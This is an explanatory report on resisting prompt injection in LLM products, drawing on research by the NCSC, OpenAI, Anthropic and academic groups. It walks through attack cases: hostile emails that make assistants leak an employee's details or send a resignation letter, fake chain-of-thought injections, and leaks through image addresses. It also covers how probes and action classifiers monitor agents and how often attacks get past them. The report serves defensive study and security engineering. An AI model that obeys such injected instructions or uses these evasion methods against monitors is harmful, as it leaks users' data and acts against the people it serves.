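# Building useful LLM products that withstand attack: security objectives, trade-offs and measures of resilience

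## Why builders aim for resilience instead of perfect safety

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. Companies build search engines, customer-service chatbots, coding assistants and email software on these models. Anyone who can add text to the model's input can try to steer it, and no known defence stops every attempt. Many builders therefore aim for resilience, which means that most attacks fail, those that succeed do limited harm, and the product keeps working.

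### Products, agents and attacks

Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, count prompts, document retrieval, stored memory, tool interfaces, monitoring and human operators as parts of an LLM product, along with the model itself. A chatbot that answers questions about a shop's returns policy has only a model, the developer's written instructions (the system prompt) and a box for the customer to type in.

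A tool is a function in ordinary software that the model can call, for instance to send an email. The model writes a request in an agreed format, and the program around it runs the function and adds the result to the text that the model processes next. An LLM connected to tools is an agent, such as a coding agent that edits files and runs tests. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, adds that agents pursue loosely specified goals and run without continuous human intervention. Tools increase the harm an attack can do. A sentence that draws an embarrassing reply from a chatbot may cause the same model to delete records if it can write to a database.

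Prompt injection is text that makes an LLM do something its user or developer did not ask for. In the direct form, the attacker types the text into the product. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* recounts how attackers used prompt injection to get Microsoft's New Bing search engine to reveal its hidden instructions. In the indirect form, the text is in content that the system reads on someone's behalf, such as a phishing email that tells an email-monitoring agent to download a malicious file.

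A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to break its developer's rules, for example by presenting a request for bomb-making instructions as dialogue for a novel. The term overlaps with "prompt injection", and usage varies. Natanzi and Tang treat jailbreaking as one possible goal of prompt injection, alongside data theft and the misuse of tools. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* uses "prompt injection" only for attacks by a third party, not by the user. For a builder, the most important difference is who the victim is. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim in an indirect injection, where the attacker may never have opened an account with the product.

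### The NCSC's argument

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, set out why builders should not wait for a complete fix. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, starts from a comparison that many security professionals make and that he considers dangerous. (He is the NCSC's technical director for platforms research; the agency does not disclose most surnames.)

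Programs query databases in a language called SQL. A carelessly written website builds its query by inserting a visitor's text directly into an SQL command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL where the site expects a surname can then get the database to run it, and may obtain every customer record. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program fixes the command in advance, leaving a placeholder for a value, and sends the visitor's text separately. The database engine never interprets that text as a command, whatever it contains, so the programmer does not have to foresee the attack.

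LLM prompts do not separate instructions from data. In *Origin Is All You Need*, Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026) write the usual assembly as $P = \mathrm{Combine}(T, C, f(I))$, where the application joins a template $T$, retrieved content $C$ and an instruction $f(I)$ built from the user's request into one prompt $P$. The model receives $P$ as a single run of tokens, the short chunks of text it operates on. David C gives the example of a recruiter's tool that tells an LLM to score whether a CV meets the requirements and then appends the CV. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the system to approve it for interview. Nothing in the system marks that line as material to be scored; as David C puts it, "there is only ever 'next token'".

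Developers can run a detector over incoming text, train the model to prioritise their instructions, or mark untrusted passages as data. David C accepts that these measures make attacks harder, but argues that each imposes a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks it, so none can separate the two as a parameterised query does. Lists of forbidden phrases are the weakest measure because an attacker can keep rewording a command.

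He proposes a different comparison, to the confused deputy, an old class of flaw in which an attacker tricks a program into using privileges that the attacker lacks. Engineers can repair a conventional confused deputy, but he argues that an LLM is an "inherently confusable deputy", whose risk builders can reduce but never remove. They can work on how often attacks succeed and how much a successful attack achieves. When a model's output drives tools, he advises builders to assume that the worst case equals handing those tools to the attacker.

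The history of SQL injection explains David C's urgency. Researchers described the flaw in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010, when a great many websites used SQL and few had dealt with the problem. Attackers breached Sony Pictures and LinkedIn, among others, according to The Record. Better defaults eventually made the flaw rare. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies put LLMs into most of their applications, this time without an equivalent fix.

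The comparison with databases also fails because agents often should follow instructions they come across in the middle of a task, while a database should never execute a customer's surname. A user may tell an agent to "do what Anna's email asks", and agents routinely take direction from tool descriptions and add-on skills. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, the University of California San Diego and elsewhere, therefore treats separating instructions from data as half the task. The system also needs a dependable way to decide which new instructions it may safely follow.

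### What is established, and what is a forecast

The absence of an enforced boundary is a fact about how engineers build standard LLMs. At each layer the model decides how strongly one token should draw on another, and in the simplified form that Zhang and colleagues give, the score is

$$a_{ij} = \frac{h_i^{\top} h_j}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the vectors that currently represent the two tokens and $d$ is their length. No term in it records who supplied either token.

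Developers wrap passages in tags that mark them as the system's, the user's or a tool's, and train the model to rank them accordingly. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether these distinctions hold inside the model. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different tags and trained simple classifiers to identify the tag from the model's internal state. They then applied the classifiers to a conversation about gardening in which gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, had reasoned before answering. The classifier gave the reasoning passages an average probability of 85% of being the model's own reasoning with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% with the whole conversation tagged as the user's words. The style of a passage therefore influenced the role the model internally assigned to it more than the tag did. Over 1,000 attempts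 to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion of roles was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

The first half of the NCSC's case is solid. The claim that prompt injection will never be totally mitigated is less certain, and David C hedges it. He calls it "very possible" that no total mitigation will come, sees "a good chance" of that, and introduces his claim about inherent confusability with "I'd argue". OpenAI shares the expectation despite its commercial interest in the opposite conclusion. Fortune (2025) quotes its view that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures that persistent attackers will always get round defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data.

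Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to turn the conjecture into a theorem. They ask for a property called Semantic-Faithful Control. Take a trusted instruction $s$ and two untrusted texts $u$ and $u'$ that mean the same thing, perhaps a request in plain English and the same request in an unusual encoding. The model's control decisions (whether to refuse, call a tool or write to memory) must then have the same probabilities in both cases:

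$$u \equiv_{\text{sem}} u' \;\Rightarrow\; \Pi_{\text{ctrl}}\,Y(s\|u) = \Pi_{\text{ctrl}}\,Y(s\|u').$$

Here $Y$ is the probability distribution over everything the model might do and $\Pi_{\text{ctrl}}$ picks out the control decisions.

Their proof combines three observations. First, a word gets the same initial vector whether a developer or an attacker wrote it, so even an ideal observer of the model's representations must sometimes misjudge the source. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the observer's error rate is at least $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \mathrm{TV})$, where TV measures how far apart the two sets of representations are and equals 1 only if they do not overlap. Second, untrusted text must feed into the computation that chooses an action, or the model could not use it. Third, training covers only a finite number of the unlimited possible phrasings. From these observations,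 they conclude that nothing inside the shared computation can guarantee the property.

The argument supports a narrower claim than its headline, namely that no amount of training yields the kind of assurance a parameterised query gives. It shows that finite training does not certify the model's behaviour on phrasings it did not cover, but not that the model goes wrong on them. The property is also very strict, since even a tiny shift in the probability of refusing violates it, and such a shift does not help an attacker. The paper assumes that trusted and untrusted representations overlap in the deeper layers, and supports this with measurements on one model of eight billion parameters. When Pant and colleagues tried five injection techniques on two small models, both models refused every time.

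The theorem does not cover models that process trusted and untrusted text in separate encoders, models whose attention structurally forbids certain influences, or systems in which an external program authorises the actions. Researchers are already changing the architecture. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) rotates the vector of every data token by a fixed angle, so that a word has one representation as an instruction and a different one as data. Without any safety training, this cut the average attack success rate across several models from 45.6% to 28.1% on one benchmark and from 14.7% to 4.9% on another. Pant and colleagues cite ASIDE as an early case of the separation their theorem calls for. More than a quarter of the attacks on the harder benchmark still worked, so a design that the theorem does not cover can remain easy to fool.

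Zhang and colleagues go further by labelling each token as coming from the operator, the model itself, the user or the outside world. The model then applies a learned adjustment to its attention scores that weakens the influence of outside text on what it writes. They report near-zero attack success on four datasets, resistance to attackers with full access to the model's internals, and usefulness close to that of the unmodified model. However, the developers tested their own design, and because the adjustment is learned, low success rates in these tests don't guarantee that it will stop the next attack. The results are still reason enough to treat the claim that the weakness "cannot be removed" as a description of the standard architecture and only a forecast about its successors. A company choosing a standard model today has to plan for the weakness to remain.

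### Resilience, robustness and safety

Security engineers were planning this way well before LLM products became common, and they called it cyber resiliency. *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems* (Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues, 2021), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as NIST SP 800-160 volume 2, defines the term as the ability to anticipate, withstand, recover from and adapt to attacks and other adverse conditions. It assumes that the adversary will get in and stay for a long time. A resilient system then keeps its essential functions running in a degraded state, and many of the listed techniques work even if nobody detects the intruder. The publication calls for as much resilience as the system's importance warrants. Ross and colleagues had large organisations and well-funded, patient attackers in mind, but assuming a breach also suits an LLM component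 that anyone with an email address can try to deceive.

Resilience is a property of the whole system, unlike robustness, which means that hostile input seldom changes a model's behaviour. If a fairly robust model controls a company's payments with no other checks, one successful attack in ten thousand attempts may be ruinous. A product may be resilient even with an easily manipulated model, if that model can only draft text for a person to read. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* counts no security violation if the surrounding system blocks a prohibited action before it runs, however thoroughly the attacker manipulated the model.

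Natanzi and Tang use "safety" to mean preventing harmful instructions, dangerous recommendations, policy bypass and unsafe execution. They list it as one of eight objectives, alongside confidentiality, integrity and availability. An assistant that emails the payroll file to a stranger fails badly on confidentiality, even if it writes nothing offensive or dangerous. A product that refuses every request causes neither kind of harm, but it is not resilient because it has stopped doing its job.

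### An email assistant

The running example is an imaginary assistant that a company gives its staff. It can read the user's inbox, search company files that the user has permission to open, and send mail from the user's address. Users typically ask it to summarise the morning's messages and answer the routine ones. Its permissions are more limited than those of an email assistant that the Australian Signals Directorate warns about, which has write access to any inbox.

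OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) identifies two things an attacker needs: a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong circumstances. In such a product, the obvious source is the inbox, because anyone can write to it. The file store is another, since company files include suppliers' PDFs, applicants' CVs and notes pasted from the web, and a hostile passage can stay there for months before a search retrieves it. The user's own request is also a source if the user is malicious or someone has stolen the account.

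The main sink is the ability to send mail. A message to an outside address can carry information out of the company, and a message to a colleague carries the user's authority, which an attacker could use to get a false invoice paid. File search leaks nothing by itself, but it widens what a leak can contain from one mailbox to everything the user can open. Builders can also overlook a sink. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on ChatGPT's Mac app in which injected instructions made the app display an invisible image whose web address contained the user's data. Loading the image sent the data to the attacker. If the email assistant's window loads remote images, data could leak the same way without the send function being used.

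In the worst outcome, a stranger sends one email, and the assistant processes it during the morning summary, searches the files for something confidential, and mails it to the stranger, while the user sees a tidy summary. This is the confused deputy problem, because the stranger uses the assistant's access to get files they could not open themselves. Similar things have happened. Lecture slides from UT Austin cite EchoLeak, a vulnerability through which one email made Microsoft's Copilot assistant send out files.

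The email doesn't have to look strange either. OpenAI reproduces one that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. It reads like a colleague's follow-up about a restructuring, with a list of tasks. The list includes a statement that the reader's assistant is fully authorised to extract an employee's name and address and submit them to a "compliance validation system". In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user asked for research on the day's emails. A filter would have had to establish that no such compliance system existed, which OpenAI compares to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

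The four verbs in the NIST definition have fairly concrete meanings for this product. Anticipating means listing the sources and sinks, including remote images, before launch. The assistant withstands an attack if the model ignores the stranger's instruction or something else stops the message from being sent. Recovery might mean disabling the send function while keeping summaries available, finding out what information leaked and telling the people affected. To adapt, the builder studies how the email succeeded and changes the model, the permissions or both.

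Builders disagree about where most of the effort should go. Some would harden the model. OpenAI, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, trains automated attackers to discover new injections and then trains its agents to resist them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues for enforcing limits outside the model, in a system that treats the model as untrusted and checks each action against a policy. A third approach, which OpenAI also recommends, is to assume that some manipulation will succeed and design the product to limit the harm, much as a shop caps the refunds its support staff can grant. The most cautious course is to keep LLMs out of the product, which David C suggests may be right where a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

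## The case for making the model harder to deceive

People use a general agent because it can do many different things, and they rarely know in advance which senders, websites and actions a task will involve. Any fixed limit on the agent therefore blocks some legitimate work along with the attacks. A model that recognises a hostile instruction, ignores it and finishes the job stops the attack without restricting the user's legitimate work. On this view, the best defence leaves the agent's abilities intact and makes successful attacks so rare and expensive that few attackers persist.

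OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) applies this reasoning to the agent in Atlas, the company's web browser. The agent clicks and types in the user's browser, so it can encounter hostile text in emails, calendar invitations, shared documents and any web page. OpenAI wants people to trust the agent as they would "a highly competent, security-aware colleague". Employers let such a colleague open post from strangers, accepting that a clever fraud will occasionally succeed. OpenAI likewise aims to make attacks "increasingly difficult and costly".

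Hardening a model also benefits every product that runs on it, including products whose builders have no security staff.

### Training on attacks

The main method is adversarial training. Developers collect injections that have worked, insert them into simulated tasks and adjust the model's weights until it completes the tasks without obeying. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to copy the actions it took when the same task contained no injection. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts the task itself and a program scores the result. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, write a typical score as

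$$r = \Phi_{\text{user}}\,(1 - \Phi_{\text{attack}}),$$

where $\Phi_{\text{user}}$ is 1 if the model finishes the user's task and 0 otherwise, and $\Phi_{\text{attack}}$ is 1 if it carries out the attacker's task. An email assistant that forwards the payroll file scores zero, and so does one that stops work when it reads a suspicious message. Refusing is an adequate response to a jailbreak, where the user's request is itself the problem. An indirect injection arrives inside material that the user needs, so the model has to ignore the hostile line and still use the rest.

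Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also uses reinforcement learning. It exposes Claude to injections in simulated web pages, including ones that sound official or urgent, and rewards it for identifying them and refusing to comply.

This training needs a large and varied supply of attacks. Manual red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, is slow. Automated red-teaming is faster, but OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* notes that it often repeats known strategies or produces new attacks that don't work.

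OpenAI built a loop that finds attacks on Atlas's browser agent and retrains the agent on them. It used reinforcement learning to train an LLM to attack the agent. While reasoning about an attack, this LLM can send a draft to a simulator, which runs the agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The LLM can revise and retest the draft several times before settling on a final version. It has an advantage over outside attackers because OpenAI does not show them the agent's reasoning.

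One attack it found was an email with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and resigned on the user's behalf. According to OpenAI, the attacking model could steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps, and it used strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red-teaming or in outside reports. OpenAI then trained the agent against its best automated attacker, concentrating on the attacks that still worked, and by 22 December 2025 it had released the retrained version to all Atlas users. It also used the attack records to improve the monitoring and safeguards around the model. The post is good evidence that the loop finds serious flaws, but OpenAI published no success rates from before and after the update, so readers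 cannot tell how much safer the agent became.

### GPT-Red

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) announced an attacking model that trains at the same time as the models it attacks, an arrangement called self-play. The company's technical paper on the project, *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), describes how each round works.

The training program picks a task, such as searching a user's files, and one of several defending models. It selects a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, usually the result of a tool call, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as posting a secret key to a web address. GPT-Red writes an attack, tries it on the defender, and revises it based on what the defender did. When GPT-Red submits a final version, the program checks that the attack stays within the rules of the scenario, inserts it into the defender's task and lets the defender continue.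 GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack is valid and achieves its goal. The defender earns a reward if it resists the attack and completes its original task. The program then updates both models.

As the defender learns to resist one strategy, GPT-Red stops earning rewards for it and has to find another. In a controlled run, the attacker's success rate fell each time the defender learned to block a strategy, then recovered when the attacker found a new one. Simple commands to ignore earlier instructions appeared early in training, and more elaborate attacks came later. Wallace and colleagues found that self-play improved the defender faster, and left it more resistant, than training against fixed LLMs prompted to attack.

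OpenAI built GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and used roughly as much computing power on it as on the reinforcement learning of its recent production models. It used GPT-Red to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6. Earlier versions of GPT-Red had supplied attacks for several previous models.

OpenAI tested GPT-Red in unfamiliar settings by recreating the scenarios of a public prompt-injection competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. Part of that gap is probably due to GPT-Red being able to try out attacks first. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack without access to the target, and did much better when it could test drafts. They also caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss. GPT-Red later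 manipulated a working vending-machine agent in OpenAI's office.

Its most instructive discovery was the "fake chain-of-thought" attack. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and the attacker imitates this reasoning so that the model mistakes the text for its own conclusions. This fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that a passage's style influences the role a model assigns to it. In one case, the user had asked for customer feedback about a database. A file in the search results contained imitation reasoning about a supposed rule that required the assistant to upload an internal folder. GPT-5.1 uploaded the folder, while GPT-5.6 noted in its reasoning that the instructions were odd and ignored them. OpenAI reports that such attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had trained on GPT-Red's attacks.

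A model can also appear safer because it refuses more requests or has become less capable. OpenAI says it tested for both, using general capability evaluations and tasks designed to reveal excessive refusals, and found that normal capabilities were unaffected. If that is right, GPT-Red comes close to the ideal for this approach, a large gain in resistance with no loss of usefulness. However, these results are all OpenAI's own. The company trained both the attacker and the defender, designed many of the tests, and sells the model that did well on them. It keeps GPT-Red internal to stop criminals from using it, which also prevents outsiders from repeating the tests with the same attacker. Wallace and colleagues add that GPT-Red has had less training on images, multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks, so the method has had less chance to strengthen models in those areas.

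### Does a model learn only the attacks it is shown?

The usual objection to adversarial training is that it teaches a model to resist little beyond the attacks in its training data. Pant and colleagues made a theoretical version of this objection, arguing that finite training cannot certify a model's behaviour on phrasings the training did not cover. Experiments are needed to show how far the resistance extends in practice.

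OpenAI tested this by withholding material from GPT-5.6's training. It ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained the model on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also withheld one dataset from each area of use, and all of agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these tests, and 89% in the best case. Scoring errors kept any model from reaching 100% on certain tests, so they may explain some of the shortfall. The model had clearly learned something more general than a list of attacks. OpenAI reports a much better result for GPT-Red's direct injections, only 0.05% of which succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. Those are a different kind of attack, so the gap does not measure the effect of unfamiliarity, but a builder who saw only the 0.05% figure would be badly misled about unfamiliar indirect attacks. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now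 using AI to attack its own AI* points out that about 3.8% of stronger injections still succeeded on a further test, which adds up over many attempts.

He et al. tested a related assumption, that finding more successful attacks produces a better defence. They used two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which both use reinforcement learning to train an LLM to write injections. Each tool attacked the same small open model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 simulated tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection.

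The researchers tested the retrained models on 40 tasks from AgentDojo, a public benchmark of everyday agent work, using three kinds of attack that had not appeared in training. One was a fixed set of injections that imitate the markers separating speakers in a chat. The other two were search programs that rewrote an injection up to about 250 times per task. For each model, the researchers recorded the success rate of the most effective attack as the worst case. Among models trained with reinforcement learning, this rate was 47.5% for the one trained on PISmith's larger collection and 27.5% for the one trained on RL-Hammer's.

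The researchers repeated the comparison with supervised fine-tuning and with a second model, Llama-8B. PISmith's larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups, but most of the differences were small. In the headline result, 19 of 40 tasks were hijacked with the larger collection and 11 with the smaller one. In the other three set-ups, the larger collection did worse by one task, worse by two and better by one. The researchers had also chosen tasks on which simple attacks had already beaten the unprotected Qwen3-4B, so the percentages overstate how often an attack on an ordinary task would succeed. The experiment shows that a larger collection does not guarantee a better defence, but it is too small to show that a larger collection usually makes the defence worse.

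According to He and colleagues, the cause is mode collapse, in which an attack tool finds one trick that works and keeps reusing it. A typical trick is to tell the agent that the user's task is already finished. Both tools give some reward for variety, but only for variety in wording. RL-Hammer's developers reported that their tool could earn this reward by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A model trained on the resulting attacks may encounter thousands of versions of a few tricks and remain vulnerable to others. Wallace and colleagues had the same problem when they trained an attacker against a single defender, and addressed it by using many defenders with different weaknesses.

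PIPETTE's remedy is to reward new strategies directly. An LLM reads each successful injection and describes how it diverts the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. Another model turns each description into a vector. The system then looks for 32 basic strategies from which it can approximately rebuild all the descriptions, by solving

$$\min_{D,\,\Gamma}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert X - D\Gamma \rVert_F^2 + \alpha \lVert \Gamma \rVert_{1,1}.$$

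The columns of $X$ are the descriptions, the columns of $D$ are the basic strategies, and $\Gamma$ records how much of each strategy goes into each description. The second term penalises mixtures of many strategies, so each description has to use only a few. When a new injection $d$ arrives, an LLM grader rates how fully the known strategies explain it, giving an explainability score $\mathrm{ES}(D, d)$ between 0 and 1. The attack tool then earns a bonus of

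$$r_{\text{cov}} = \Phi_{\text{attack}}\,\bigl(1 - \mathrm{ES}(D, d)\bigr).$$

A working attack that uses an entirely new trick scores close to 1, while a reworded old one scores almost nothing. The system rebuilds its list of strategies every 25 training steps, so a new trick soon stops scoring well.

The table shows how many of 40 tasks were hijacked in the worst case for models trained on each collection of attacks.

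| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 8 | 2 |

Training on PIPETTE's attacks gave the best defence in every row, and they were also the largest collection for both models. A large collection therefore did no harm when its attacks were varied. Supervised fine-tuning appears to give the strongest defence, but it also made the models less useful, and a model that completes few tasks is bound to be harder to hijack. Llama-8B completed 40.21% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks before fine-tuning on RL-Hammer's attacks and 15.46% afterwards.

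He and colleagues therefore changed the defender's training as well. Their model learns to check, before it acts, whether the latest tool result tries to redirect it and whether each planned action serves the user's request. A second change addresses a weakness in the usual score, which is zero for the whole task and gives no hint of where the model went wrong. During training, the developers know exactly which text is the injection. They can compare how likely the model is to write each token $y_j$ after a note telling it to ignore the injection ($z^{+}$) and after a note telling it to obey ($z^{-}$):

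$$r_{\text{tok}}(y_j) = \log \frac{\pi(y_j \mid H', z^{+}, y_{<j})}{\pi(y_j \mid H', z^{-}, y_{<j})}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the model's probability and $H'$ is the task so far, including the injection. A positive value means the token belongs to the safe course of action, and training makes such tokens more likely.

With both changes, Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than the 61.86% before any hardening, and Llama-8B also kept its usefulness. The search-based attacks succeeded 0% to 10% of the time against three hardened models. The most vulnerable was gpt-oss-20b, where the success rate of the more effective search fell from 92.5% of tasks before hardening to 10% afterwards.

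These are again the developers' own tests, and He and colleagues acknowledge their limits. The attacking LLM had only four billion parameters, and a stronger attacker or more attempts might do better. The largest model they hardened had 27 billion parameters. Nobody has compared the grader's ratings with human judgement, and the researchers do not claim that narrow coverage is the only cause of the difference between the collections. They ran a single cycle of attack and training, so they could not find weaknesses that appear only in the hardened model.

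Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* suggests that buyers ask a vendor how many distinct techniques its testing covered, because a count of successful attacks mostly measures how much testing the red team did.

### Probes and action classifiers

Even a well-trained model will sometimes follow injected instructions, so developers add detectors that inspect either the model's input or the actions it is about to take.

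A probe is a small classifier that works on a model's hidden state, the vectors the model computes as it processes text. The simplest kind calculates

$$p = \sigma(w^{\top} h + b),$$

where $h$ is one of those vectors and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. To choose the weights $w$ and $b$, developers collect hidden states from cases with and without an injection and fit the formula to tell them apart. The probe costs very little to run because the model has to compute $h$ anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which concerns Google's models, contrasts this with monitors that process the full text in another language model. Such a detector takes about a second for each item, according to *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026).

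Probes can also detect information that the model fails to act on. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) describes cases in which a model registers a risk internally, or even mentions it, but still makes the unsafe tool call.

Anthropic uses a probe in the "auto mode" of Claude Code, its coding agent, which lets the agent work without asking permission for each step. Anthropic says the probe scans files, web pages and other tool results before they reach the agent. If a result looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, the system adds a warning that tells the agent to treat the content as suspect and keep to what the user asked for. The content still gets through, so a false alarm need not prevent the agent from completing the task. Some detectors discard whatever they flag, which can leave many tasks unfinished. He and colleagues tested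 one called PromptGuard on Qwen3-4B under the chat-marker attack. It held the attack success rate to 0.24%, but the agent completed only 16.19% of the users' tasks, compared with 58.10% for PIPETTE's hardened model. A warning, however, works only if the model follows it.

Published accuracy figures for probes may overstate how well they detect attacks. Researchers commonly report AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless case. Probes for agents have reached 0.93 to 0.98, where 0.5 would be guessing. But *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* points out that the harmless examples in the usual test come from other moments of the same attacked conversations, so a probe can score well by responding to a passage's position, length or formatting. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) cites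 a related result, in which probes were much less accurate on datasets they weren't trained on. A builder should therefore test a probe on the product's own traffic before relying on a published score.

Many builders cannot make a probe because it needs access to the model's internals. Customers of a closed model get only its output, so they depend on the provider to run one. *DriftNet* (2026) describes an alternative that looks for signs of injection in the log of an agent's actions, which customers can record themselves.

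An action classifier checks each proposed action before the surrounding program carries it out. In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate Claude model does this in place of a human approver, comparing the action with a set of criteria. According to Backslash Security, a software security company, this classifier considers only what the user asked for and what the agent is about to do. It does not see the agent's reasoning, because an injection may already have shaped that reasoning, and a persuasive justification could then lead the classifier to approve a dangerous action.

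Anthropic reports that the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of acceptable actions and misses 17% of the ones it should stop. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation, tested it on 253 actions in tasks where the user's instructions deliberately left the permitted scope unclear and no outsider was trying to deceive the agent. It found a significantly higher miss rate, largely because the classifier did not monitor some file edits. These results are better evidence about careless actions than about resistance to attack, though a determined attacker might find the unmonitored edits too. Human approval is a weak alternative, at least for routine commands. In a test described on the website Hyrax, people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. People caught about 5% once they had answered 50 or more prompts in a session.

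### When a second layer helps

Suppose one injection in twenty gets past the model and a detector misses one in ten. It is tempting to multiply the two and conclude that one in two hundred will succeed. The correct calculation is

$$P(\text{both fail}) = P(\text{model fails}) \times P(\text{detector fails} \mid \text{model fails}),$$

and the last term equals one in ten only if the two fail independently. If the injections that fool the model are the same ones that fool the detector, the detector adds nothing and one in twenty still succeeds.

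Anthropic's tests of Claude for Chrome, its browser extension, show how much the second term can vary. An automated attacker combined known injection techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. Against Claude Opus 4.5 alone, 8.0% of attacks succeeded. The rate was 7.6% with the extension's original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. The original safeguards stopped only about one in twenty of the attacks that would have succeeded against the model alone, and with two to three thousand attempts behind each figure, that difference could be due to chance. The improved safeguards stopped more than four in five. For the less resistant Claude Sonnet 4.5, the original safeguards reduced the rate from 13.8% to 10.8%, stopping about a fifth of successful attacks. A plausible explanation is that Opus 4.5 already resisted most of the attacks the original safeguards could catch. Anthropic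 improved both its classifiers and the way the system responds when they flag something, and the figures do not separate the two effects.

Attackers make the failures of different defensive layers less independent. An attacker who can test drafts against the complete product keeps the ones that beat every layer at once, even if such attacks would rarely arise by chance. Builders can make the failures more independent by giving each layer different information.

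A detector that reads the "compliance validation system" email, which asked for an employee's address, can check the story no better than the model can. An action classifier that has never seen the email has a much easier task. It compares the user's request for a summary of the morning's messages with the assistant's next action, which is to send someone's home address to an outside organisation. The two don't match, whether or not the compliance system exists.

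This works only while the user's request is narrow. If the user has told the assistant to deal with whatever is in the inbox, sending the address could count as part of the job, and the classifier then has to judge the story. OpenAI advises Atlas users against such broad instructions because they make it easier for hidden content to influence the agent. But broad instructions are a large part of a general agent's appeal. The layers around the model are therefore least independent in the uses that hardening is meant to protect.

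## The case for limits enforced outside the model

Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", argues in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) that stopping 99% of attacks is a failing grade in application security, because the attacker's job is to find the 1% that gets through. Supporters of external limits want agents to have the kind of assurance that parameterised queries give databases.

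Limits enforced outside the model are designed on the assumption that an attack on the model will succeed. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) states that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful side effects. At a minimum, the agent must lose access to any tool that could damage the system or leak its data. Its output needs limits too, since a link can carry stolen information and a manipulated summary can mislead the next agent that reads it. Willison (2025), in a blog post on the paper, assumes that whoever gets text into a prompt controls everything the model produces afterwards, including its tool calls.

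Security then depends on a fairly small amount of ordinary code. Engineers can read it, test it and sometimes prove that it has certain properties, and an attacker can't change how it behaves by rewording an attack. David C advises designers to concentrate on deterministic safeguards, meaning limits enforced by ordinary code, instead of just trying to keep hostile text away from the model. OpenAI invests in hardening, but it also tells enterprise customers that authorisation controls must keep working when an agent is mistaken or misaligned.

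### Rules for a whole session

The simplest rule came out of an exchange on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista, which David C quotes. When an LLM processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. If $P_{\text{user}}$ is the set of things the user may do, and $P_1, \dots, P_n$ are the corresponding sets for everyone whose text the model has read, the rule leaves the model with

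$$P = P_{\text{user}} \cap P_1 \cap \dots \cap P_n.$$

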